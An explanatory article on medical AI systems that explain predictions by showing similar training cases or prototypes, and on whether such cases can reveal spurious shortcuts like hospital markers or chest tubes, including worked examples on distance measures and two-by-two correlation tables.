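# Explaining medical AI by showing similar training cases, and whether those cases can separate spurious correlations from real ones

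## What it means to explain a prediction by similar cases

To explain a prediction by similar cases, a medical AI system shows the clinician earlier patients who resemble the current one, along with their outcomes. For example, a radiologist might see the output "pneumonia, 83%" for a chest X-ray, next to the X-rays of five earlier patients, four of whom turned out to have pneumonia. The radiologist can then compare the six images and judge whether the resemblance makes medical sense. Computer scientists also call this method case-based or example-based explanation.

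The earlier patients usually come from the training data, the records or images from which the model learned. Each training case is one patient's record or image with its known outcome. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. A prediction is the finished model's output for a patient whose outcome nobody knows yet.

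Finding patients who resemble the new one requires a measure of similarity, which a neural network can provide. On the way to its prediction, the network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers are coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and training tends to put images that lead to similar predictions near one another. The clinician sees the new patient's nearest neighbours, which are the training cases whose embeddings lie closest to the new patient's. Comparing the X-rays pixel by pixel works badly, because two images of the same disease differ in the patient's size and position and in the exposure.

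*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a working tool of this kind for CT scans of the lung. The radiologist draws a rectangle around a suspicious area, a network converts the area into coordinates, and within a second the software finds the closest matches among more than five billion small patches from 6,542 earlier scans. Experts had labelled 19 lung patterns in those scans, such as emphysema and honeycombing, and the developers trained the network to place patches with the same pattern close together. Close matches therefore probably show the same pattern, but they don't necessarily come from patients with the same disease, since several lung diseases can produce one pattern, and it is even less certain that those patients had similar outcomes.

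### Comparison with heat maps and feature lists

An explanation by similar cases shows the clinician other patients like this one and what happened to them. Most explanations of medical AI take other forms, which score parts of one patient's data. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction, and a list of important features scores the contribution of each item in a patient record, such as age, temperature or a blood value. Unlike these, a set of similar cases doesn't mark which features made the cases similar. Five X-rays might all show both a hazy patch in the lower lung and a pacemaker, and the clinician couldn't tell from the images alone which of these the model had matched on.

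*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for microscope slides, sorts explanation methods by the question a pathologist wants to ask. It recommends heat maps to show where the model focused, attribution scores to show how much each feature contributed, and examples and named clinical concepts to explain why the model decided as it did, in terms a pathologist would use. It also suggests using nearest neighbours when a slide looks ambiguous. If the closest training cases carry conflicting labels, the model has probably not learned a coherent representation of that region of the data. But the review cautions that this evidence does not by itself explain why a prediction may be unreliable, and suggests reading it alongside a heat map or something similar.

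Innani and colleagues also argue that heat maps cannot distinguish spurious correlations from causal reasoning. This is true of the map alone, but a person reading it can sometimes tell the difference. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Zech and colleagues used heat maps to examine a chest X-ray model and found that the "L" and "R" side markers on the films were driving its predictions. The maps showed only the location, but the researchers knew that a letter on a film is not a sign of disease. This works when the suspicious feature is in one visible place, and much less well when it is something like the overall contrast that one scanner produces. Another weakness, reported in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022), is that heat maps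 often highlight the same regions whichever diagnosis they are supposed to explain.

### Origins

The idea of explaining a prediction by similar cases is older than today's neural networks. In the early 1980s Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Such a program's answer is easy to explain because the retrieved case is the actual basis for it.

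Medical image search began as a separate line of work, meant to find pictures rather than explain a model. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, cites the 1999 system ASSERT as an early example. Doctors outlined the relevant regions of a CT scan by hand, and simple image-processing algorithms then compared them. Systems of that generation were limited by the semantic gap, the difference between the features software could measure, such as brightness and texture, and the terms radiologists think in, such as "spiculated mass". Networks that learn their own embeddings have narrowed the gap, but the review still lists it as an open problem.

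Also in 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using cases to explain models that do not reason from cases. Their example was a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. A trained network stores only the strengths of its internal connections, not the patients it was trained on. Caruana's group therefore recorded the activity of the network's hidden layer, the numbers it computes between input and output, for the new patient and for every training case. The explanation was the training case whose activity was closest to the new patient's in straight-line distance. Many systems still use this method, though with larger networks. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, point out that the 1999 paper contains no detailed results on how well the method worked and no trial with users.

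In the same year, Shin and Park in South Korea also paired neural networks with case retrieval, first to predict yields in semiconductor manufacturing. They measured similarity on the original input features rather than on the hidden layer, and gave more weight to features the network depended on. They calculated one of their weightings by setting a feature to zero, recording how far the prediction moved, and averaging the result over the whole training set. In the mid-2000s, Nugent and Cunningham in Ireland instead computed new weights for each new case by changing its features and observing how the network's output changed. These choices matter to the clinician because a different weighting retrieves different patients from the same archive. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) report that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings,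 and argue for selecting cases by how useful they are as explanations.

Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results from this scattered literature and found 34 papers, describing 21 distinct systems, that paired a neural network with case retrieval to explain the network. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model.

An older distinction separates explaining how a system reached an answer from explaining why the answer is a good one. For a neural network, similar cases are the second kind of explanation. A separate program looks them up after the network has made its prediction, so deleting them from the archive without retraining the network would not change the prediction. They give the clinician evidence that bears on the prediction, and perhaps a clue to how the network works, but they do not show how it reached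 the prediction.

Such a clue can still be valuable. Keane and Kenny give the example of a network that reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its nearest training images look like sixes but are labeled "0", so anyone who can read digits can see the source of the error. A wrong label on an X-ray is harder to spot. A correlation between correct labels and an irrelevant feature is even harder to spot, because no single case looks wrong.

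### Use in hospitals

Clinical use has lagged far behind the research. In a May 2026 review, Spada and colleagues state that clinical radiology has no commercial system for content-based image retrieval, which means searching by what an image shows rather than by keywords. They report that 48% of European radiologists say they actively use AI, but for detection, classification and reporting. In pathology, they say two search tools, SMILY and Yottixel, have shown that the approach is feasible, but they find no tool in widespread diagnostic use.

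The statement about radiology is too strong. The Vienna company contextflow, whose research prototype Röhrich and colleagues tested, sells a chest CT product with a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Its product page, *ADVANCE Chest CT CE Mark*, lists the retrieval of similar cases from a curated collection among the product's functions. An earlier contextflow product is described as content-based image retrieval in beudamed's *contextflow SERACH Lung CT*, an entry in what appears to be an unofficial copy of the EU device register. The entry lists that product as on the market in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands. Siemens Healthineers has a similar application, which searches more than 800 CT cases covering 78 diagnoses of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame and scar the lungs. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) tested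 it inside the company's viewing software in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*. They describe the viewing software as commercially available, which leaves open whether hospitals can buy the search function.

Products that retrieve similar cases are on sale, but that does not mean the method is in routine use. The radiologists quoted on contextflow's page praise its disease measurement, its tracking of changes over time and its help in recognising patterns. None mentions the similar cases. Radiologists who do look at retrieved cases in these products use them largely as reference material for their own diagnosis. Spada and colleagues list nine uses for image retrieval, and explaining an AI's output is only one of them.

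The obstacles Spada and colleagues describe include a shortage of archives with confirmed diagnoses and a risk to privacy. A similar case with a wrong or unconfirmed diagnosis can mislead more than it helps. Because the system shows real patients' cases, a rare finding can make someone identifiable even without a name. They also stress that similarity depends on the task. The shape of a lesion matters most for a diagnosis, while the change since the last scan matters most for judging a treatment. Current systems nonetheless represent everything in one embedding, and they know of none that lets the clinician choose the kind of similarity when searching.

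### What a retrieved case might show

Suppose a new patient's five neighbours all had pneumonia and their images all share a visible feature. A clinician could draw several conclusions from this, each requiring different evidence.

- What does the model treat as alike? The neighbours bear on this directly, as long as the search uses the model's own embedding.
- What did the model rely on? A shared feature is a candidate and no more, since the images share many others. A better test is to hide or alter the feature and see whether the prediction changes.
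- Is the association between the feature and pneumonia more than chance? That depends on how many cases there are, and on the base rate, which is how common the feature or the disease is in the whole data set. Five neighbours do not reveal the base rate.
- Does the association hold elsewhere? Answering this takes external validation, a test on patients from a source that played no part in the training.
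- Is the association causal? If so, changing the feature would change the patient's risk. Researchers need an experiment to establish that, or a careful argument from other data.

An answer to the second question is easily mistaken for an answer to the last. Innani and colleagues use "causal validity" to mean that a region of an image influences the model's prediction. A side marker can meet that definition without having any effect on the patient's lungs.

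A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that does not hold for new patients or at new sites. It can arise from sampling noise. In a small data set, for example, patients who had their X-ray on a Tuesday may happen to have pneumonia more often. Adding more cases from the same source tends to remove such a chance correlation. A spurious correlation can also arise from how the data were collected. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the look of a portable image can predict serious illness. A feature like that is called a shortcut when a model uses it in place of signs of disease.

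A genuine correlation holds in new patients and at other sites, whether or not it is causal. Pneumonia causes haziness on X-rays everywhere, so haziness helps predict pneumonia without causing it. Stained fingers go with lung cancer because smoking leads to both. Smoking is a confounder, a third factor linked to both the feature and the outcome. A confounder does not always make a correlation spurious in the sense used here. Smoking stains fingers and damages lungs in any city, so stained fingers remain a useful warning sign. But if the confounder is the hospital where the X-ray was taken, the correlation may well disappear at another hospital.

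### An example with two hospitals

In a hypothetical example, researchers train a model to detect pneumonia on 2,000 chest X-rays, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. Some images show a small metal marker, which staff at hospital A place on patients far more often than staff at hospital B do.

| | X-rays | With pneumonia | With metal marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 40% | 90% |
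| Hospital B | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

Within each hospital, the marker is unrelated to pneumonia. It appears on 90% of images at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. In the pooled data, the marker and pneumonia are correlated because both are more common at hospital A. The hospital is the confounder, and the marker is a potential shortcut. A clinician who receives a prediction from this model sees the nearest neighbours' X-rays and outcomes, but not which hospital each image came from.

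## Finding similar cases: embeddings, distances and prototypes

Most of the work happens before a new patient arrives, when a program passes every training case through a neural network and stores the resulting embeddings with the known outcomes. For a new patient, the program computes an embedding with the same network, measures its distance to each stored embedding and displays the closest training cases. The number of cases it displays is usually written k.

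SMILY, a search tool for microscope slides built by Google researchers, works in this way. It cuts each slide into patches of 300 by 300 pixels and turns each patch into 128 numbers (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019, *Similar image search for histopathology*). Tissue on a slide has no natural top or bottom, so SMILY stores each patch in eight rotated and mirrored versions and uses whichever is closest to the query. It also drops any result within 1,000 pixels of another, because otherwise the list could fill up with near-copies from one spot on one slide. Two results can still come from the same patient, since a slide may be 100,000 pixels wide, so a pathologist who counts outcomes among the results should check how many patients they represent.

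### Measuring distance

Two measures are common. The Euclidean distance between embeddings a and b is the straight-line distance between two points:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Cosine similarity compares only the directions in which the two embeddings point from the origin. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

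Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, its Euclidean distance from the origin. Which case is closest can depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and the new patient's embedding is (2, 1).

| Training case | Embedding | Outcome | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | Pneumonia | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| B | (1, 2) | No pneumonia | 1.41 | 0.80 |

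The nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is B, who did not have pneumonia, but the nearest by cosine similarity is A, who did. A's embedding is the new patient's with every number doubled, and doubling does not change cosine similarity. If the program first rescales all embeddings to length 1, both measures rank the cases in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

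Developers can also train a second network to do the comparison. A learned comparison can capture relationships that a fixed formula misses, according to *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging models that compare images with stored examples. But a learned score is harder to interpret than a distance.

When the archive holds fewer than k good matches, a program that always retrieves k cases fills the remaining places with poor ones. *MKG-CARE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing medical images, therefore varies the number of cases. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each similarity score and the next, and cuts the list where this value exceeds a threshold. With scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.60, the values are 0.02 and 0.38, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the first two cases. The clinician then sees fewer weak matches,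 but also has fewer cases to judge from.

### Choice of embedding

The embeddings can come from any network that turns images into numbers, and what the neighbours explain depends on which network is used. Embeddings from the diagnostic model's own hidden layers retrieve patients whom that model represents similarly. If the embeddings come from a separate, general-purpose encoder, the retrieved patients may be similar in ways that the diagnostic model doesn't use at all.

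SMILY uses a general-purpose encoder trained on about 500 million photographs of people, animals and objects in 18,000 classes, but no pathology images. In training, the network received three photographs at a time, two from one class and one from another, and learned to place the matching pair closer together. This training was only partly effective for tissue. When Hegde and colleagues searched with patches of prostate tissue, at least one of the top five results showed the same tissue feature, such as an artery or a nerve, in 62.0% of searches. The rate was 44.2% for an older method with hand-designed features and 28.3% for random selection. In a test across three organs, 65.3% of searches found the right feature, but only 40.0% found it in the right organ.

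That may be good enough for a pathologist who wants reference images. But SMILY's results would be weak evidence of how another model reached its diagnosis, because the two networks learned different things from different images.

In the two-hospital example, suppose the pneumonia model relies on the metal marker. Its own embedding will probably place images with the marker near one another, so most of the neighbours will show it. A general encoder might match on body size instead and retrieve images with and without the marker, which would hide the model's reliance on it. Conversely, if the encoder matches on the marker but the diagnostic model does not use it, the clinician will suspect a shortcut that isn't there.

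The model's own embedding is the better choice for finding shortcuts, but it has limits too. Each hidden layer of a network produces its own list of neighbours. Even the last hidden layer can hold information that barely affects the prediction, such as a patient's sex, and the neighbours might then all be women. Closeness in an embedding also does not measure how much a training case shaped the model, which influence scores estimate.

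### Visual and clinical similarity

Whether two images that look alike are useful to compare depends on the task, in pathology as in radiology. A pathologist might want images that match in organ, cancer, stain or tissue structure. Hegde and colleagues argue that a tool should return a range of results when it has no information about the purpose of the search.

This ambiguity makes search tools hard to test. Developers usually count how many of the retrieved images share a label with the query. Wei, Kurtz and Cloppet (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation*, object that one label captures little of an image and that relevance comes in degrees. They compare the medical concepts in the two images' captions instead, and give partial credit for closely related concepts:

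relevance = (shared concepts + λ × related concepts) / all concepts

They set λ, the credit for a related concept, to 0.5. Suppose one caption yields the concepts "CT" and "veins" and another yields "CT" and "blood vessels". One of the three distinct concepts is shared, so a strict comparison gives 1/3. The other two are directly related, so each earns half credit, which raises the relevance to (1 + 0.5 × 2) / 3, or 2/3. Retrieving images by this measure gave only slightly better results than using the strict one. For example, the share of the top five results showing the right organ rose from 94.3% to 94.6%. The captions yielded only 3.4 concepts per image on average, so there were few opportunities for partial credit, and the measure cannot detect a match on something captions rarely mention, such as a scanner's contrast or a metal marker.

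Another approach is to retrain the encoder on pairs of clinically similar images. Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026) collected 86,144 such pairs in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*. They used citations because doctors who publish a case report often cite earlier reports of similar patients. For each pair of linked reports, language models identified why one cited the other and matched figures whose captions described the same type of scan, body region and abnormality. The language models did not process the images, so the pairs do not depend on how any image encoder measures similarity.

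Retraining an existing encoder, BiomedCLIP, on these pairs improved retrieval in every tested category of scan, anatomy and diagnosis. In an example chosen for illustration, the query was a CT image of an aneurysm in the artery of the spleen. The matching image from another patient ranked 29th of 7,844 candidates before retraining and first afterwards. Both searches used the same archive, so the change in ranking was due entirely to the new embedding.

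Shmueli and colleagues also let the user add a short text naming the finding of interest, and retrieval improved more with the text than without it. This partly provides what Spada and colleagues found missing in radiology, a way for clinicians to choose the kind of similarity they search for. Naming a finding focuses the search on one abnormality, but it does not let the radiologist search for cases with a similar growth rate or response to treatment.

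### Search controls in SMILY

In pathology, SMILY's developers had tried to give users this kind of control. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how they designed the controls over several months with three pathologists. The pathologists wanted to tell the software which features mattered, and their interest could shift within a single case, for instance from inflammation to the tissue around it.

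SMILY received three controls, none of which alters the network itself.

- **Region.** The pathologist crops the image to one structure, such as a single gland, and SMILY uses the crop as the new query.
- **Example.** The pathologist picks a few good results. SMILY averages their embeddings and searches from that average, ignoring the original image.
- **Concept.** The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

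Each slider moves the query's embedding along a direction that represents one concept. To find these directions, two pathologists marked which of 100 images showed each concept. For each concept, a simple classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the concept from those without it. The concept increases in the direction V, at right angles to this boundary. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the query's embedding q to q + 0.5 × V, and SMILY retrieves the neighbours of that point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set of labels.

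Pathologists tested the controls by rating, on a seven-point scale, how strongly a wanted feature appeared in the results. They did not know which results came from a refined search. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples and from 2.6 to 5.4 with the sliders. The sliders sometimes also brought in unrelated features. At its maximum setting, the fused-gland slider returned some images of harmless connective tissue, whose small dots look like heavily fused glands.

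These controls could help a clinician check a suspicious match. One of the concepts was overstaining with eosin, a pink dye, which is an artefact of slide preparation. If all the neighbours of a heavily stained slide show cancer, a pathologist can move the slider to reduce the staining and see whether the new neighbours still do. But someone has to think of the artefact first and label images that show it. Because the embedding comes from a general encoder, the result describes the archive's images and wouldn't show whether a separate diagnostic model relies on staining.

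Cai and colleagues also had twelve pathologists read six difficult prostate images each, three with the controls and three with a plain ranked list. With the controls, the pathologists found the retrieved images more useful and rated the system as more capable. Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but the study was too small to detect a subtle difference.

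### Models that decide by comparison with prototypes

Unlike a separate search tool, a prototype model uses the comparison to make its prediction. It stores prototypes, each an example or part of one, and calculates its output from how closely the new image matches them.

The best-known model of this kind is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 for ordinary photographs. It learns several prototypes for each class (ten in the original experiments), each representing a small part of a training image. For example, it might predict a bird's species by matching its beak to the beak in one training image and its wing to the wing in another.

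Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, adapted ProtoPNet to breast X-rays. Radiologists use the margin of a mass as a sign of cancer, so the model, IAIA-BL, first classifies the margin as circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). A spiculated margin suggests a malignant mass. The model makes its prediction in four steps.

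1. A network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and turns each of the 196 patches into 512 numbers.
2. The model computes the squared Euclidean distance d between each patch and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity score, s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.
3. For each prototype, the model averages the scores of the best-matching 5% of patches, which is about ten patches. ProtoPNet uses only the single best patch.
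4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each margin type, and a weighted sum of the three margin scores gives the probability of cancer.

The similarity score falls quickly with distance. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1.

Suppose, to simplify, that there is one prototype for each margin type, and that a new mass has similarity scores of 2.4 for spiculated, 0.7 for indistinct and 0.3 for circumscribed. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own margin type and −1 for the others. The total score for spiculated is then 2.4 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, while the totals for indistinct and circumscribed are −2.0 and −2.8. Converting these totals to probabilities gives about 95% for spiculated. Training later adjusts the weights. The finished model has eleven prototypes: four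 spiculated, four circumscribed and three indistinct.

During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real image. The training program therefore repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same margin type. The radiologist can then see the mammogram that a prototype came from, and the model uses that same patch in its calculation.

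Prototypes can still capture shortcuts. To discourage this, Barnett and colleagues penalized prototypes that matched outside the relevant areas, which a radiologist had marked in 30 training images. For the remaining images, the penalty applied to matches outside the mass. In one of their examples, a model trained without the penalty matched on irrelevant parts of the image, while the model trained with it matched on the spikes. The design also limits shortcuts because the last step receives only the three margin scores, and its training cannot change the earlier steps. A shortcut can therefore affect the cancer probability only if the earlier steps count it as evidence of a margin type.

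#### Later designs

With ProtoPNet and similar models, the user has to guess what a prototype stands for. A patch of lung might represent haziness, a rib or the edge of the heart. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) instead ties each prototype to a named concept, such as "lung opacity" or "enlarged heart". Its model, CSR, compares each prototype with image patches by cosine similarity and keeps the highest value.

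Doctors can inspect CSR's prototypes and delete the bad ones before anyone uses the model. The examples that Huy and colleagues show for deletion are typical shortcuts: a pacemaker for an enlarged heart, screws or braces for fracture, and a tube for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that has learned to recognise the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. These prototypes are strong evidence that stored examples can reveal a spurious correlation, at least when the shortcut is a visible object that a doctor recognises.

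Doctors can also correct CSR while reading a case. They can reject a concept, which sets its similarity scores to zero, or draw a box around an area so that the model ignores it or gives it more weight. The model then recalculates its prediction. The new prediction partly reflects the doctor's judgement, so it is no longer an independent second opinion.

Some models use whole patients as prototypes. ProgreSpine, which Le and colleagues include in their survey, estimates a spine's age from an MRI scan by taking a weighted average of the ages of the patients whose prototype scans are closest. If those patients were 60, 64 and 70, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would be 63.2 years.

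MKG-CARE also uses retrieved cases in its prediction, in two steps. It first combines the new image's representation with information about the retrieved cases, including their diagnoses and the symptoms that experts recorded, to make an initial prediction. It then runs each retrieved case through the same model, weights the resulting predictions by similarity and confidence, and blends them with the initial one. Xu and colleagues present the weights as a record of how much each case contributed, but this record is incomplete because the retrieved cases have already affected the initial prediction. The blending step also uses the model's predictions for the retrieved cases rather than their known outcomes. If the model relies on a shortcut that the new patient and the retrieved cases share, its predictions for all of them will agree because of that shortcut.

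### Whether the displayed match is the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used to make its prediction. Prototype models have an advantage because they make predictions by comparing the input with prototypes, but the match shown to the user can still differ from the one the model computed.

One cause is that a patch carries information from outside its borders. Each layer of a typical image network combines every position with its neighbours. If those neighbours are the eight surrounding positions, then after ten layers a single position depends on a square of 21 by 21. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, which widens the area further. Le and colleagues warn that a displayed patch may therefore depend on pixels outside its box. In the two-hospital example, the screen could show a box around a hazy patch of lung while the match depended partly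 on a metal marker nearby. The radiologist would see a sensible explanation and have no reason to suspect the marker.

The same problem weakens corrections made by drawing boxes. CSR sets the similarity scores inside a rejected box to zero, but only after the network has mixed information from neighbouring positions, so patches just outside the box may still contain information from inside it.

Some later models address the cause directly. Proto-BagNet, which detects deposits called drusen in retinal scans, uses a network whose patches depend only on a small, fixed area of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation keeps the same network but improves the display. ProtoPNet's maps are blurry because they are made by stretching a coarse grid over the whole image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation instead traces each match back through the network's layers to the pixels that produced it.

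The display may also leave out part of the calculation. One model that estimates fetal age from ultrasound shows four prototypes, which account for about 80% of its reasoning on average. Other models add the output of an ordinary network to that of the prototypes, so their predictions could depend mostly on the network, which the display doesn't explain.

Few studies check for any of this. Le and colleagues searched for studies up to November 7, 2026, found 486 that used prototypes in medical imaging, and analysed 101 in detail. Of these, 26 gave explicit explanations, 20 by showing parts of images and six by showing whole cases. Only four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. Most of the others showed a few hand-picked images, measured properties of the prototypes, or checked whether the highlighted areas overlapped with lesions that experts had marked. Overlap shows that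 the highlighted area is medically sensible, but the model may still have used something else.

These figures reflect new designs more than everyday practice. For the two most common tasks, classifying images and outlining structures in them, the 101 studies include only those that introduced a new prototype mechanism. Le and colleagues also excluded tools that search a fixed archive after the prediction, such as SMILY, so the figures do not show how often anyone tests these tools.

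The four studies used different tests. In the study of Prototypical Relevance Propagation on chest X-rays, researchers replaced the pixels that a map marked as unimportant and checked whether the image remained similar to the prototype. In the study of MProtoNet, a model for brain tumours, researchers removed the parts of the scan marked as most important and measured the change in the prediction. The Proto-BagNet test kept only the patches that best matched the prototypes. In the study of PIP-Net, a prototype model, on skin and bone images, researchers added artefacts to the images and switched prototypes off, again measuring the change in the prediction.

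A complete test has to check that removing the highlighted region lowers the similarity to the prototype, and that removing the prototype changes the prediction. None of the four studies checked both. A prototype might match the highlighted region but have little effect on the prediction, or it might strongly affect the prediction through pixels that aren't highlighted.

A prototype that passes both tests can still be medically unsound. For example, a pacemaker can be a faithful prototype for an enlarged heart. Such a prototype is still useful for finding spurious correlations, because it shows a doctor that the model relies on the pacemaker.

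### Marking the regions that make two images similar

A method called BiLRP shows which regions made two images similar, which ordinary retrieval does not. It takes the dot product of the two embeddings, the numerator of the cosine formula, and traces it back through the network to pairs of regions, one in each image. If two brain scans have a dot product of 10, BiLRP might attribute 7 to a pair of matching areas near the skull, 2 to the two tumours and 1 to everything else. It draws lines between the matching regions, with stronger lines for larger contributions.

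In *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification*, Šefčík and Benesova (2021) applied BiLRP to a model that classifies gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as low-grade or high-grade. They trained the model on slices from a public collection of MRI scans and used its hidden layers to find similar cases. The model was right 72% of the time, but many of the lines BiLRP drew between similar slices joined areas outside the tumours. The similar slices alone would not have revealed this, because every slice contained a tumour and the pairs could have matched on that.

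Šefčík and Benesova then measured the problem with a related method that scores how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They calculated the share of the total that fell inside the tumour:

tumour score = relevance inside the tumour / relevance in the whole brain

The average was 0.26 for low-grade tumours and 0.22 for high-grade ones. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the tumours. If a tumour filled a tenth of the brain in a slice, a model that used all areas equally would score 0.10, so a score of 0.22 would mean that the model favoured the tumour. Šefčík and Benesova also tried a version of the score that corrected for tumour size, but judged that the uncorrected one described the model's behaviour better.

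They retrained the model to minimise a loss equal to the usual prediction error divided by the tumour score, which penalised the model for relying on areas outside the tumour. They also tested stronger penalties by squaring or cubing the score.

| Training | Accuracy | Tumour score, low-grade | Tumour score, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Divided by the score | 79% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
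| Divided by the score squared | 72% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Divided by the score cubed | 74% | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The tumour score was expected to rise, since the new training rewarded it directly. Accuracy is more informative, and it did not rise steadily with the score. The mildest penalty gave the highest accuracy, and the squared version did no better than the original model. This may be because the tissue around a tumour contains some genuine information about its grade, which a strong penalty makes the model discard. BiLRP showed where the matches lay, but telling whether a correlation in those areas is spurious or genuine would require scans from another source.

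## Choosing the comparison: similar patients with different outcomes

A clinician who sees five similar X-rays, all from patients with pneumonia and all showing the same small metal marker, may conclude that the marker is correlated with pneumonia. But every X-ray in the archive might show that marker, so the clinician also needs to see X-rays from patients without pneumonia.

### The two-by-two table

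Whether a feature is correlated with a disease depends on four counts, which statisticians arrange in a two-by-two table.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | a | b |
| Feature absent | c | d |

The two are correlated if the disease is more common, or less common, among patients with the feature than among patients without it. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, measured the strength of such a relationship as the difference between the two rates, ignoring the sign:

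ΔP = | a / (a + b) − c / (c + d) |

ΔP is 0 when the rates are equal. It is 1 when everyone with the feature has the disease and nobody without it does, or the reverse. In the two-hospital example, the pooled counts are:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 370 | 630 |
| No marker | 130 | 870 |

Pneumonia occurs in 37% of patients with the marker and 13% of patients without it, so ΔP is 0.24. All four counts affect ΔP, including the 870 patients who have neither the marker nor pneumonia. If there were only 221 of them and the other three counts stayed the same, pneumonia would be equally common in both groups and the correlation would disappear.

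A common mistake is to compare the number of people who fit a pattern (a + d) with the number who break it (b + c). Jenkins and Ward give an example with eye and hair colour. Eight of ten blue-eyed people are blond, as are four of five brown-eyed people. Nine of the fifteen fit the pattern that blue eyes go with blond hair and six do not, yet 80% of each group is blond, so ΔP is 0. More people fit the pattern than break it only because blue eyes and blond hair are both common. The same can happen in a medical archive where most patients have the disease and most images show the feature.

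A display of similar patients who all had pneumonia leaves b and d empty. If the embedding also groups images with the marker together, c will be close to zero whatever the true rate is. The clinician then has one useful count, a = 5, and cannot calculate either rate.

Retrieving the nearest neighbours regardless of diagnosis helps a little, because some of them may not have had pneumonia. If all five neighbours have the marker and four had pneumonia, the clinician can estimate a pneumonia rate of 80% among similar patients with the marker. But the clinician still can't compare that with the rate among similar patients without the marker, which might also be 80%.

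### Smedslund's experiment with student nurses

People often judge a correlation from the top left cell alone. Smedslund (1963) gave student nurses a pack of 100 cards, each representing a patient, with letters standing for symptoms and diagnoses. The students looked through the pack once and judged whether symptom A was useful for diagnosing disease F.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes one version with no correlation. Symptom A appeared on about 50 cards, and F on half of those. Since the correlation was zero, F must also have appeared on half of the cards without A. Even so, 18 of the 19 students thought there was at least a weak relationship, and several thought it was strong.

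More than half of them relied only on the number of cards that showed both A and F. A smaller group asked how many of the cards with A also had F, which ignores the bottom row of the table. Others declined to generalise and said that the relationship was present in some patients and absent in others. None of the 86 participants across all versions of the experiment understood that the judgement requires all four counts. Jenkins and Ward add that the judgements were unrelated to the actual correlation, but that more students saw a link when more cards showed A and F together.

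Smedslund's conclusion that adults without statistical training have no adequate concept of correlation is probably too strong. *Perception of correlation reexamined* (Beyth-Marom, 1982) objects mainly to his instructions, which asked about "the extent to which A is a useful symptom in the diagnosis F". This wording may have steered the students towards cards with both letters. When Shaklee and Tucker later asked people directly to compare how likely an event was under two conditions, 42% used the correct method. A review of this research, *“The Concept of Correlation in Adults” Comes of Age* (2020), finds that people's judgements also depend on their expectations, the size of the counts and the way they see the data.

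Presentation matters most for retrieved cases. Beyth-Marom describes an experiment by Ward and Jenkins in which people judged whether cloud seeding had produced rain. Those who saw only a two-by-two table of counts did much better than those who saw the cases one at a time, but people who saw the table after the individual cases did not improve in the same way. A clinician who looks through retrieved images before reading a summary is in a similar position, so it may be better to show the counts first.

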